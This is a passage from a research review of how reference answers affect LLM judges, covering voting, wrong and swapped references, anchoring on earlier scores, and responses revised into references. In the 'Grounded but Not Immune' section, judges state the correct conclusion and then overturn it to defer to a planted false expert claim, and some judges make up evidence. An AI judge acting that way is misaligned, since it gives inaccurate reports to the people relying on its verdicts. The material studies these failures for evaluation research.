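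Even the 1.6-point gain is in doubt, because GPT-4o's RefEval score on LLMBar-Adversarial with its own unrevised references is 86.8% in one part of the paper and 88.9% in another. Nothing in the paper explains the difference. If 88.9% is right, the revised references did not help GPT-4o.

This experiment shows that fixing references known to have failed recovers some of the errors. That is a more accurate summary than the abstract's, which says that "human-written" references improve strong judges. The result is useful for anyone who maintains a benchmark with a fixed set of instructions, because a person can check the few references behind the disputed verdicts and leave the others alone. The experiment does not show what would happen if people wrote all 319 references.

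### Voting over several references

Another way to deal with a bad reference is to use more than one. Shi and colleagues collected references from five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Judges did better with references from any one of these models than with the reference-free prompts. The researchers then had each judge compare every pair several times, with a different reference each time, and took the majority verdict.

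With RefEval, voting raised the eleven judges' average over four datasets from 78.2% to 78.9%. Accuracy rose on LLMBar-Natural (1.7 points) and InstruSum (1.1), but barely changed on LLMBar-Adversarial (74.9% before voting, 74.8% after). This is roughly what one would expect if the five models mostly understand the Adversarial instructions in the same way. When their references agree, the judge makes the same comparison each time and repeats any mistake. References for summaries select different facts, so voting can offset the quirks of a single reference.

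Most of the gain from adding references comes by the third. In a separate table, the average is 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The 81.4% is higher than any single-reference average elsewhere in the paper, so only the differences are of much use. Five references need five judging calls for each order of each pair, plus five calls to write them, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of a point or less.

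Putting three references into one prompt takes less compute, but it worked less well. The better of the two multi-reference prompts averaged 76.2% over the same four datasets, below RefEval and RefMatch with a single reference. Both multi-reference prompts also lacked the rules about extra content, so this result doesn't show that putting several references in one prompt can't work.

### Newer judges

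No published study appears to have rerun RefEval or RefMatch on the judges of 2026. These judges can gain on LLMBar only where they still make errors. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several 2026 judges without references on all 419 pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 74.2%, GPT-5.6 scored 87.8% without reasoning and 89.6% with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 91.4%. The strongest judges could therefore gain at most about nine to ten points, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, could gain up to 26.

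Small open judges also still score poorly on LLMBar-Adversarial. In October 2026, *VERA*, which presents a method for keeping judges reliable, reported 65.0% for a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Those scores are close to the 67.8% that the 2024 judges averaged with the Ref-Free prompt. If RefEval is still useful, it is probably for judges of this size.

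In newer experiments on long outputs, Chen and colleagues kept the reference and added a rubric. Average accuracy over eight judge set-ups fell from 58.7% to 57.9%. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest without any aid, rose from 47.4% to 55.5%, but Qwen3-Max, the best with a reference, fell from 67.4% to 62.5%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 47.9% to 45.5%. Input limits may explain part of the loss, because prompts containing long outputs, a reference and a rubric were sometimes too long for a model, and these failures counted as errors. Still, only two of the eight set-ups improved, so extra guidance for using a reference does not reliably help current models.

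A judge that reasons can still benefit from a reference in at least one setting. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests judges on tool calls, in which an AI agent passes values such as a date or an account number to software. The judge decides whether each value is the one the conversation calls for. A reference derived from the full conversation improved every judge tested on every benchmark, and neither more context nor letting the judge think helped as much. Each value is usually either right or wrong, so the task is more like arithmetic than like judging a travel post.

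Newer judges may also use a reference with less prompting. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), another study of tool-calling agents, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently gave lower scores when they could see the reference, but ranked the agents in broadly the same order. In the news-summary experiments of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given both the article and a reference summary seemed to rely mainly on the summary, possibly because checking one short text against another is easier. Wording like RefMatch's, which increased reliance on references in judges that were neglecting them, could make such a judge rely on its reference too heavily.

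Subramanian's own test of references shows how that can go wrong. The judges were 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference for each prompt, and the judge decided only whether a response's final answer agreed with it, which reduces RefMatch to a single question. This worked very well on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is factually or logically correct. Kev-4B, a small open model, scored 88.0%, compared with 68.3% when it graded each response against a checklist.

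On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, 11 of the 14 models did worse with the single question than with the checklist. Kev-4B's accuracy dropped most on instructions that set a precise requirement, from 50% with the checklist to 28% with the single question. Guessing would give 25%. A response can agree with the reference's final answer and still break a rule about format or wording, which a judge told to check only for agreement can miss.

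## Experiments with deliberately wrong references

Researchers can test how much a judge relies on its reference by deliberately making the reference wrong and checking whether the verdict changes. Two studies do this with factual questions, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, wrong references lead judges to reject correct answers, while in the other, judges disregard wrong references even though their task is to grade by them.

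### A corrupted answer key

Fifteen of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) corrected these by hand and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with answers by domain experts. Each BFF-Bench question took about an hour to create. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers then dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

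Five of the models also served as judges, grading with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. In the pairwise test, every pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, and a verdict that changed when the order of the responses was swapped counted as a tie. The table gives F1 scores for that test, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

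| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human-written | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

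On questions a judge could answer, its own reference helped nearly as much as the expert's, at least for the three strongest judges. On questions it could not answer, its own reference made almost no difference on average, while the expert's raised every judge's score by at least 0.28. Even Qwen, the smallest judge, scored 0.78 with the expert's reference on questions it had got wrong, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o without a reference on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong.

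The benefit of a judge's own reference did not extend to grading one response at a time. Even on questions the judges could answer, four of the five had lower F1 scores with their own reference than with none, and GPT-4o's score did not change.

Krumdick and colleagues then changed the human-written references in two ways. In the "wrong" condition, people edited each reference to reach a false conclusion while keeping its style. In the "random" condition, the judge received the reference for a different question. The prompt stayed the same throughout, including the statement that "the reference answer is always correct".

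The judges rejected a very high share of correct responses when the reference was a slightly wrong answer to the right question, but not when it was a random answer to a different question. Presumably, the judges detected that the random reference was irrelevant and evaluated the response without it.

GPT-4o sometimes rejected a wrong reference. In one case, the question was about the difference between annuities and individual retirement accounts, and the edited reference swapped the two definitions. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and marked a correct response as correct, against its instructions. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

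The design makes the human-written references look better than they might elsewhere, because the analysts who supplied the labels saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct. A judge given the human-written reference was therefore using the same reference as the labellers. In *HREF*, by contrast, the annotators never saw the reference. Human authorship also seems to have mattered little, since GPT-4o's references did nearly as well once the researchers kept only those that people had judged correct.

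### Swapped answers

In *Judging Against the Reference*, published in January 2026, Lee and colleagues took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced the reference with a different name or term. For one question, the reference is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with Joyce John II, a person from the same dataset who is not a footballer. A plausible swap, supplied by GPT-5, replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

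Each question also had two one-sentence candidate answers, one that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference. The judge graded both candidates under both references. Since its task was to grade by the reference, the correct verdicts reverse when the reference changes. For example, if the reference is Lehmann, the judge should accept the candidate that answers Lehmann and reject the one that answers Buffon.

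For six of the thirteen judges tested, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost when the swapped reference replaced the original, averaged over the four datasets. The last column gives their accuracy on SciQ, a science question dataset, after random swaps. Most judges did worst on SciQ.

| Judge | Loss, random swaps | Loss, plausible swaps | SciQ accuracy, random swaps (%) |
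|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 13.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.2 | 4.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 29.9 | 7.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26.3 | 5.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 6.7 | 1.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 95.3 |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% here, because half of the answers contradict the reference. GPT-4o's 49.8% on SciQ is close to that, and Lee and colleagues confirm that the steepest drop came on candidates that matched the false, swapped-in reference, which the judge marked wrong. Rejecting every answer can't fully explain Llama's 36.2%. Even if Llama rejected every candidate that matched the reference, it must also have accepted at least 28% of the true answers that the reference contradicted.

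The paper's conclusion that the failure persists in stronger judges holds for larger models but not for judges trained to reason. Larger models in the same family were no better and sometimes worse. Thinking, however, cut Qwen-3-30B's loss on random swaps from 29.9 points to 6.7, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

Several further tests support the explanation that the judges were relying on their own knowledge. When the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the swapped reference, the loss almost vanished, so the judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer. Swapping in a famous person such as Elizabeth II caused a larger loss than swapping in an obscure one. Facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly, caused smaller losses than facts that never change.

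Changes to the prompt, all tested on GPT-4o, had mixed results. A more direct instruction to grade by the reference reduced the average loss on random swaps from 36.5 points to about 24 but made little difference on plausible ones. Adding worked examples barely helped. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 13.6 points to 7.6 but slightly increased it on random ones, and on SciQ it raised the loss from 48.7 points to 66.2. The extra steps apparently led GPT-4o to reject references that seemed absurd. This result is odd given how much built-in thinking helped Qwen, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

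### Which judges follow a bad reference

Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its results conflict less than the two titles suggest. The wrong references in *No Free Labels* were careful edits that kept the style of an expert's answer, so they resemble the plausible swaps far more than the random ones. GPT-4o overruled some plausible swaps, as it overruled the muddled definition of an annuity, but it still graded by the reference 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset.

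A judge's knowledge matters as much as how the reference reads. Lee and colleagues kept only references that the judges took to be false. The finance questions in BFF-Bench had no such filter, and the judges often didn't know enough to object to a wrong reference. For example, a judge that doesn't know the formula for a bond's yield can't notice that someone has altered it. GPT-4o got 32% of the benchmark wrong, and the other four judges got between 48% and 64% wrong.

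The studies also differ in which verdicts they could observe. In *No Free Labels*, the wrong reference contradicted every correct response, but an incorrect response matched it only if it made the same mistake. The experiment could therefore show a wrong reference causing judges to reject good answers, but could rarely show it causing them to accept bad ones. The swapping test included both cases, and judges failed to follow the reference most often when it matched a bad answer. Together, the results suggest that a wrong reference is more likely to make judges that don't reason at length reject a good answer than accept a bad one.

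A change in strictness could account for part of this. Judges without a reference tend to be generous. *Do Before You Judge* found this with exam answers, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found it in a broader test, in which 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation. A reference gives the judge grounds to mark a response down. This mostly lowers the scores of wrong answers when the reference is right, but a wrong reference lowers the scores of correct answers too.

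A wrong reference should do little harm when it contradicts both responses in a pair. This would explain why judges in *No Free Labels* performed only slightly worse when they used their own references on questions they had got wrong, since those references usually matched neither response. A wrong reference does real harm when one of the responses makes the same mistake, which is most likely if that response comes from the same model as the judge. Krumdick and colleagues indeed found that judges were more inclined to accept their own incorrect responses than others', and that the gap was especially large when the judge used its own reference or none.

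The instructions cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies told the judge to grade by the reference. The judges, however, have changed since then. Most now reason before they answer, and if GPT-5 and the thinking Qwen are typical, such judges follow a false reference almost as closely as a true one when told to. This is useful for marking exams, but anyone using unchecked references loses the accidental protection they had when older models resisted false ones.

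### Applying a reference and judging adherence

Whether overruling a reference counts as a mistake depends on the task. In the swapping test, each verdict that is right by the reference is wrong by the facts, and the other way round. So if a judge's accuracy by the reference is R,

accuracy by the facts = 1 − R

GPT-5's score on SciQ changes from 95.3% to 4.7%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 36.2% to 63.8%, although the verdicts are the same in both calculations. GPT-5 scores 4.7% because it followed the prompt, not because it is bad at science.

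Lee and colleagues scored judges on whether their verdicts agreed with the reference, whereas Krumdick and colleagues scored them on whether their verdicts were factually correct, even when the reference was wrong. In the wrong-reference condition, the judge was told that the reference was always correct, so a judge that fully complied would have misjudged every correct response. GPT-4o did not follow the wrong annuity reference, which counted as a success there but would have counted as an error in the swapping test.

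Evaluators have good reason to want a judge to follow the reference even when it conflicts with the judge's training. A dataset may contain facts that changed after the judge was trained, or answers that are true only within a story or under a company's own rules. The person who wrote the questions knows the right answers in these cases, but a judge that relies on its training will mark them wrong.

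Judging instruction adherence is different because the standard is the instruction, which is in the prompt, and the reference is one attempt at following it. If the two conflict, the judge should go by the instruction. In the cube example, the judge would set aside a reference that gives only the general formula.

The two tasks also treat extra content differently. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of judges on short factual questions, told its human graders that an answer is correct if it means the same as a reference answer. If the reference is "December 20", the answer "December 20, in Paris" passes as long as the added detail is not wrong. The same answer would violate an instruction to give only the date.

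Prompts for judging adherence still often borrow the language of exam marking. The RefEval prompt, for example, states that the reference is correct. This probably did no harm in Shi and colleagues' tests, where most of the references were good, but it doesn't permit the judge to overrule a reference that is wrong.

### Why a confident claim sways a judge

A reference influences a judge through both its content and what the prompt claims about it. Some experiments test the effect of such claims alone by giving the judge a verdict, score or label without a sample answer.

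*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, which tested four judges that could gather their own evidence. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's work and tools to check it, for example by running code or querying a database. The judge first graded the work normally, then graded it again with one false sentence added to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

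That sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case the agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and would ordinarily have scored the work 0.99, but it deferred to the supposed expert, gave 0.70 and failed it. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then went against it. These two judges changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence.

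Brown and colleagues varied the sentence to see which properties mattered. Stating that a fault was present influenced the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, far more than asking it to check for one. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and attributing the sentence to a domain expert had more effect than attributing it to another language model. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than a neutral sentence of the same length. Assurances in judge prompts, such as "The reference answer is always correct", are also unhedged assertions, so they may increase reliance on the reference beyond what its content would produce.

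On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. Likewise, in the reference experiments, bad information led judges to reject good work more readily than to accept bad work.

Earlier scores can similarly bias a judge's ratings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included an invented earlier score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. The average rating fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

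In a closer look at a single text, GPT-4.1 gave about the same rating whether the invented score was 1.0 or 3.9. It seems to have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong, rather than adjusting its rating toward the number. The prompt also added an attempt number, so the score may not explain the whole effect. Brown and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Li, Dou and colleagues, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, for the finding that a score attached to a reference answer anchors the judge's own score.

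The same team tested wrong labels on 441 real marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes. GPT-4.1 correctly classified 167 of the 219 messages in one group. When the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier round, 17 of those 167 verdicts switched to that label. This effect is small compared with the losses in the swapping test, which suggests that a stray label affects a judge less than a reference it must use.

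Labels that name an answer's source also shift verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled both candidates in 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. When "human" replaced "expert", the difference was only seven points, which could be noise with 100 pairs. In creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a 22-point difference between "human" and "language model".

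None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. The explanations therefore can't show how much a judge relies on its reference, although GPT-4o occasionally flagged a reference as wrong. These experiments also don't show how a label on the reference itself would affect the judge. A simple way to measure that would be to give the judge the same reference text under different headings, such as "expert answer", "strong AI assistant" and "one possible answer".

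### Warning the judge

A warning might reduce over-reliance on confident claims. Brown and colleagues added one line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the share of correct verdicts that the judge reversed after seeing a false claim fell from 18% to 5%. However, the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected after seeing a true claim also fell, from 30% to 12%.

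A warning is therefore worth adding when the references are doubtful, but not when they are good. Suppose, for illustration, that references moved a judge at the same rates as these sentences did. The judge from the earlier model is right on 80 of 100 pairs by itself. Say its references point the right way on 95% of those 80 pairs and on half of the other 20. Without a warning, the references correct 3.0 verdicts and spoil 0.7, a gain of 2.3. With the warning, they correct 1.2 and spoil 0.2, so the gain falls to 1.0. If the references point the right way on only half of all pairs, the judge loses a net 4.2 correct verdicts without the warning and 0.8 with it.

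Other results for warnings are equally mixed. On the marketing messages, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier labels removed the average loss of accuracy. On a rating task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a similar warning left the total effect of the invented scores about the same, and step-by-step analysis increased it. Both results come from one model, and the rating result from a single text.

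### What may not transfer to instruction adherence

The experiments with deliberately wrong references use factual questions, most of which have one short answer. Three differences make it risky to apply their numbers to judging instruction adherence.

Older judges resisted a false reference because it contradicted their existing knowledge. A reference that misreads the instruction can be entirely true, like the cube formula, so that knowledge doesn't help the judge detect the error. The judge has to compare the reference with the instruction instead. This should be easier in one respect, since both are in the prompt, but the evidence here doesn't show whether judges make the comparison.

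The random references in *No Free Labels* come closest to references that misread the instruction, since they also answer a different question. They did little harm, but an answer about bond prices is obviously out of place in a problem about train times. The misreadings that matter for adherence are near misses. A reference on "bigger fish to fry" looks plausible under an instruction about "smaller fish to fry" and, unlike the bond answer, will closely match the worse response in an LLMBar pair.

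Matching is also simpler when there is one right answer. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.645 with neither. They point out that part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. A good response to an open-ended instruction rarely does, so the benefit of a good reference and the damage from a bad one are likely to be less clear-cut.

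LLMBar's Neighbor subset already contains most of the materials for a direct test. The worse response in each pair answers a neighbouring instruction, so a researcher could have a model write a fresh answer to that instruction and show it to the judge as the reference. It would nearly always be closer to the worse response, so g, the share of pairs on which the reference points the right way, would be close to zero. The formula from earlier in the report then reduces to accuracy = (1 − λ)a, and the judge's reliance can be read off directly:

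λ = 1 − (accuracy with the misleading reference) / (accuracy with no reference)

A judge that scores 80% alone and 60% with the misleading reference would have a reliance of 0.25. Reference answers to the correct instruction would give a second estimate, and a gap between the two estimates would show whether the judge can distinguish good references from bad ones. Running everything twice, telling the judge once that the reference is always correct and once that the instruction takes priority, would show how much of the reliance comes from the prompt.

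## Good answers that do not resemble the reference

The wrong references in those experiments gave false answers or answered a different question. A correct reference can also mislead a judge when a good response differs from it, like the list of health tips that shares no tip with the reference. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *RevisEval* and proposed making the reference by revising one of the responses being compared.

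### Closeness to GPT-4's answer

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to the MT-Bench questions as references and grouped the response pairs by how similar the responses were to them. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using the vectors a small language model assigns to their words. The more similar the responses were to the reference, the more often reference-based verdicts matched human preferences. GPT-4's reference-free verdicts were about equally accurate in every group, so the high-similarity pairs were not simply easier to judge.

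In this result, according to the paper's caption, the reference-based verdict went to whichever response had the higher BERTScore. The rising accuracy therefore shows how well closeness to the reference predicts preference (the g of the earlier formula), not how well GPT-4 judges with a reference in its prompt. GPT-4 was also the strongest of the six models that wrote the MT-Bench responses. Its responses probably resemble its reference most and probably won most of their comparisons, which would produce some of the rise by itself.

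### Stories with another plot

A second test used human-written references. Two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B tuned on GPT-4's evaluations, scored one text at a time. The table gives each judge's Kendall correlation with human scores. This is the percentage of text pairs that the judge and people rank in the same order, minus the percentage they rank in opposite orders. A value of 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

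| Task | Tuned Llama: no reference | Human reference | Revised response | GPT-4: no reference | Human reference | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 27.8 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Translation | 30.8 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Turning data into text | 38.8 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Story endings | 25.7 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |

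Human references helped both judges with translations and summaries but made both much worse at judging stories. The tuned judge's score on stories fell from 25.7 to 8.8. If there were no ties, this would mean that its agreement with people on story pairs fell from 63% to 54%, while GPT-4's fell from 62% to 59%.

A story can continue in many directions, and a reference follows only one. In one example, a two-year-old is eating an apple. In the human ending, he chokes at a party and spits out the piece, while in the model's ending he brings apples from class and drops them. People gave the model's ending 3.8 out of 5. With the human ending as the reference, GPT-4 gave it 1 and described it as less fluent and coherent than the reference. The score rose to 3 when the reference was a cleaned-up version of the model's own ending. However, GPT-4 also gave it 1 with no reference, so the human reference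 did not cause that mistake.

Varying the wording of the reference does not solve the problem, since ten paraphrases of the choking story all have the same plot. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method from Tang and colleagues (2024), which has a model paraphrase each human reference ten times and averages the judge's scores. On stories, this raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with people (another measure of agreement between rankings) from 24.9 to 27.4, but GPT-4 reached 33.3 with no reference.

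### Why a reference helps on LLMBar and hurts on AlpacaFarm

In the pairwise tests, GPT-4 judged with no reference, with its own direct answer, or with a revised response. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Pairs | No reference | GPT-4's own answer | Revised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 1,284 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 501 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 |

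Using its own answer as a reference raised GPT-4's judging accuracy by 7.3 points on LLMBar and lowered it by 3.2 points on AlpacaFarm. In each LLMBar pair, one response follows the instruction and the other breaks it. Almost any sound reference shares something with the first that the second lacks, such as being about the right idiom. In many AlpacaFarm pairs, both responses are acceptable, and the label is based on which one most of four annotators preferred. Which response is closer to GPT-4's answer then depends on choices the instruction left open.

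One AlpacaFarm instruction asks for the correct word group for "Happy, Joyful". The first response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the second, which people preferred, is "Emotions". GPT-4's own answer was that the two words are synonyms, which is reasonable but matches neither response. With this reference in the prompt, GPT-4 faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first.

The order of the responses also affected GPT-4's verdicts more on AlpacaFarm when it had its own answer as a reference. Swapping the responses changed 22.2% of verdicts, up from 20.0% without a reference. On LLMBar, the figure fell from 17.9% to 11.2% with the reference. One would expect this if the reference makes the better response clear on LLMBar but distracts GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm.

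The AlpacaFarm loss is only 16 pairs and could be chance, but it agrees with the other evidence. Human references made Llama-70B worse at judging brainstorming responses in *HREF*, and self-generated references slightly hurt 25 open models on MT-Bench and InstruSum. The tuned Llama judge started at 61.1% on AlpacaFarm and gained 4.4 points from GPT-4's answers. Under the simple formula, references that point to the preferred response on about two-thirds of pairs would help that judge and hurt GPT-4.

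### Making the reference out of a response

Zhang and colleagues' remedy has three steps:

1. Pick one of the two responses at random.
2. Ask a model to revise it so that it follows the instruction better. The prompt includes the other response as guidance and warns that it may not be better. If the chosen response is already good enough, the model should return it unchanged.
3. Give the judge the instruction, both original responses and the revised text, which the prompt calls "a reliable reference answer".

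For the word-group pair, the revised text was the single word "Emotions". With this text as the reference, GPT-4 now chose the second response, as people had. But the reference was identical to the second response, so the choice had already been made during revision. The method works partly by moving the decision from the judge to the reviser.

When the judge scores a single response, the comparison shows how much the reviser had to change. A good story with an unusual plot needs few changes, so it still scores well.

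Zhang and colleagues also tried two other ways of revising. When they asked for one text based equally on both responses, the model tended to force them together into something illogical. When they revised each response separately, each revision favoured the response it came from. They give no figures for either method.

The method they kept has a milder form of the second problem, because the revision starts from one response and may stay close to it. Suppose a revision of the better response always stays closest to that response. Let q be the share of pairs in which a revision of the worse response ends up closer to the better one. Since each response has an equal chance of being chosen,

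g = (1 + q) / 2

A reviser that only fixed typos would have a q near 0, and its references would favor the better response half the time. For references to help a judge whose unaided accuracy is a, q must exceed 2a − 1. For GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm, at least 42% of the revisions that start from the worse response would have to end up closer to the better one. For a judge with 90% accuracy, the figure is 80%.

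Averaged over the three datasets, GPT-4 scored 78.3% with revised references, 76.4% with its own answers and 74.9% with no reference. On AlpacaFarm, the evidence that revised references work better than its own answers is fairly strong. The two kinds of reference led to different verdicts on about 108 pairs, and the verdicts with revised references were right on 26 more of those pairs than they were wrong. The evidence for a gain over no reference is weaker, since about 114 verdicts changed and the net gain was only 10 pairs. Revision clearly avoids the harm of a direct reference on open-ended pairs, but it may not be better than using no reference.

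The gains can't come entirely from greater similarity between the reference and the responses, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain them. In data-to-text tasks, revision raised average similarity from 59 to 76, but GPT-4's correlation barely changed. For stories, similarity rose only from 13 to 28, yet the correlation rose from 17.6 to 25.1. Revision probably matters most when the original reference and the response reflect different choices, which is rare when the data fixes the facts.

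The method also requires generating more references. A model writes one direct reference per instruction but one revised reference per pair of responses, so comparing 20 models with one baseline on 500 prompts takes 500 direct references or 10,000 revised ones.

### Does a revision keep the misreading?

On LLMBar, revised references did slightly worse than direct ones, by about four pairs. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that each instruction there has a single golden response. Another possible reason is that a revision can preserve the error it was meant to remove. In the cube example, a reviser might correct the worse response's clumsy description of the formula but still not use the side length of 4, so the reference would be a polished version of the wrong response.

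The revisions can't have kept their misreadings often. If they always had, the references would have been closer to the better response only half the time, and GPT-4 would have lost accuracy instead of gaining 6.4 points. In the simple model, a score of 79.0% requires g to be at least 79%, so at least 58% of the revisions that began with the worse response must have ended closer to the better one.

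Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the correctness of LLMBar responses and revisions from 1 to 5. The original responses averaged 3.2 and the revisions 4.75. On Neighbor and GPTInst, where the worse response answers a different question, the revisions averaged just over 4.7. If GPT-4o gave a 2 or lower to every revision that preserved a misreading of the instruction, at most about 9% of the revisions in those two subsets could have done so. But GPT-4o gave these ratings without a reference, and LLMBar consists of responses that fool reference-free judges. The paper's two printed examples don't show whether revision removes misreadings, because neither original response was based on one. One revision corrects the conversion of 15°C from 77°F to 59°F, and the other restores duplicates missing from a sorted list.

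The paper argues that an error kept by the reviser would do no harm anyway. Suppose the first response contains an error and two good passages, and the second contains the same two passages and a third good one. A reviser that starts from the first response and fails to delete the error will still add the third passage. The result is equally close to both responses, so the judge does no worse than it would without a reference. This argument holds only if the responses overlap and the reviser borrows from the second. The two cube responses share only their topic, and nothing would lead a reviser that keeps the misreading to borrow the number 96.

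A revised reference is safer than a fresh wrong answer but adds little when the reviser can't find the error, as often happens on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues paired wrong answers from GPT-4o with versions that GPT-4o had corrected using the official solutions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in judging these pairs was 68.6% without a reference, 55.8% with its own answer as the reference, and 69.2% with a revised reference. A model that can't solve a problem presumably revises toward the response it would have chosen anyway, so the reference mostly repeats its own judgment.

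How much revision improves an answer also depends on the models involved. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), models revised their answers once using a judge's feedback. The average score rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and feedback from Qwen3-30B-A3B always helped more than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B. Those judges also had a rubric. Nobody appears to have checked by hand how often a reviser without a rubric fixes an answer to the wrong question.

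### Do references bias people too?

Machine translation researchers have argued over a similar problem with human raters. Raters who don't know the source language can judge a machine translation by comparing it with a human one, but they might favour translations that happen to use the same words as the human translation.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference affects human ratings of 100 sentences machine-translated from Chinese into English. Twenty English speakers rated from 1 to 5 how much of a human reference translation's meaning each machine translation conveyed. They were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference. Raters with the same reference agreed more (kappa 0.197) than raters with different ones (0.163), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1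 is perfect agreement. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters.

In one example, the machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself." The lower score may be fair, because raters were asked how much of the reference's meaning the translation conveyed, and the second reference doesn't mean quite the same thing as the translation.

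In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) rechecked the statistics and found the margins of error too narrow. The original analysis had repeatedly sampled 20 pairs of raters without replacement and cut off too much of the resulting spread. With the standard method, the margins for the two agreement figures overlap. Ma and colleagues also dismiss the 0.76-point gap between the groups' averages, because individual raters with the same reference differed by up to 0.97 points.

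The second objection is less convincing, because an average of five raters should vary much less than one rater does. Within the four groups, the gap between the most and least generous rater averaged 0.77 points. If references made no difference, the averages of four such groups would typically span about 0.3 points, but they spanned 0.76. So the reference probably affected the scores. Resemblance doesn't explain the pattern, though, because the group with the highest scores had the reference that shared the fewest words and phrases with the machine translations, according to BLEU, and the group with the lowest scores had one that shared nearly the most. Some references may contain more meaning for a translation to miss.

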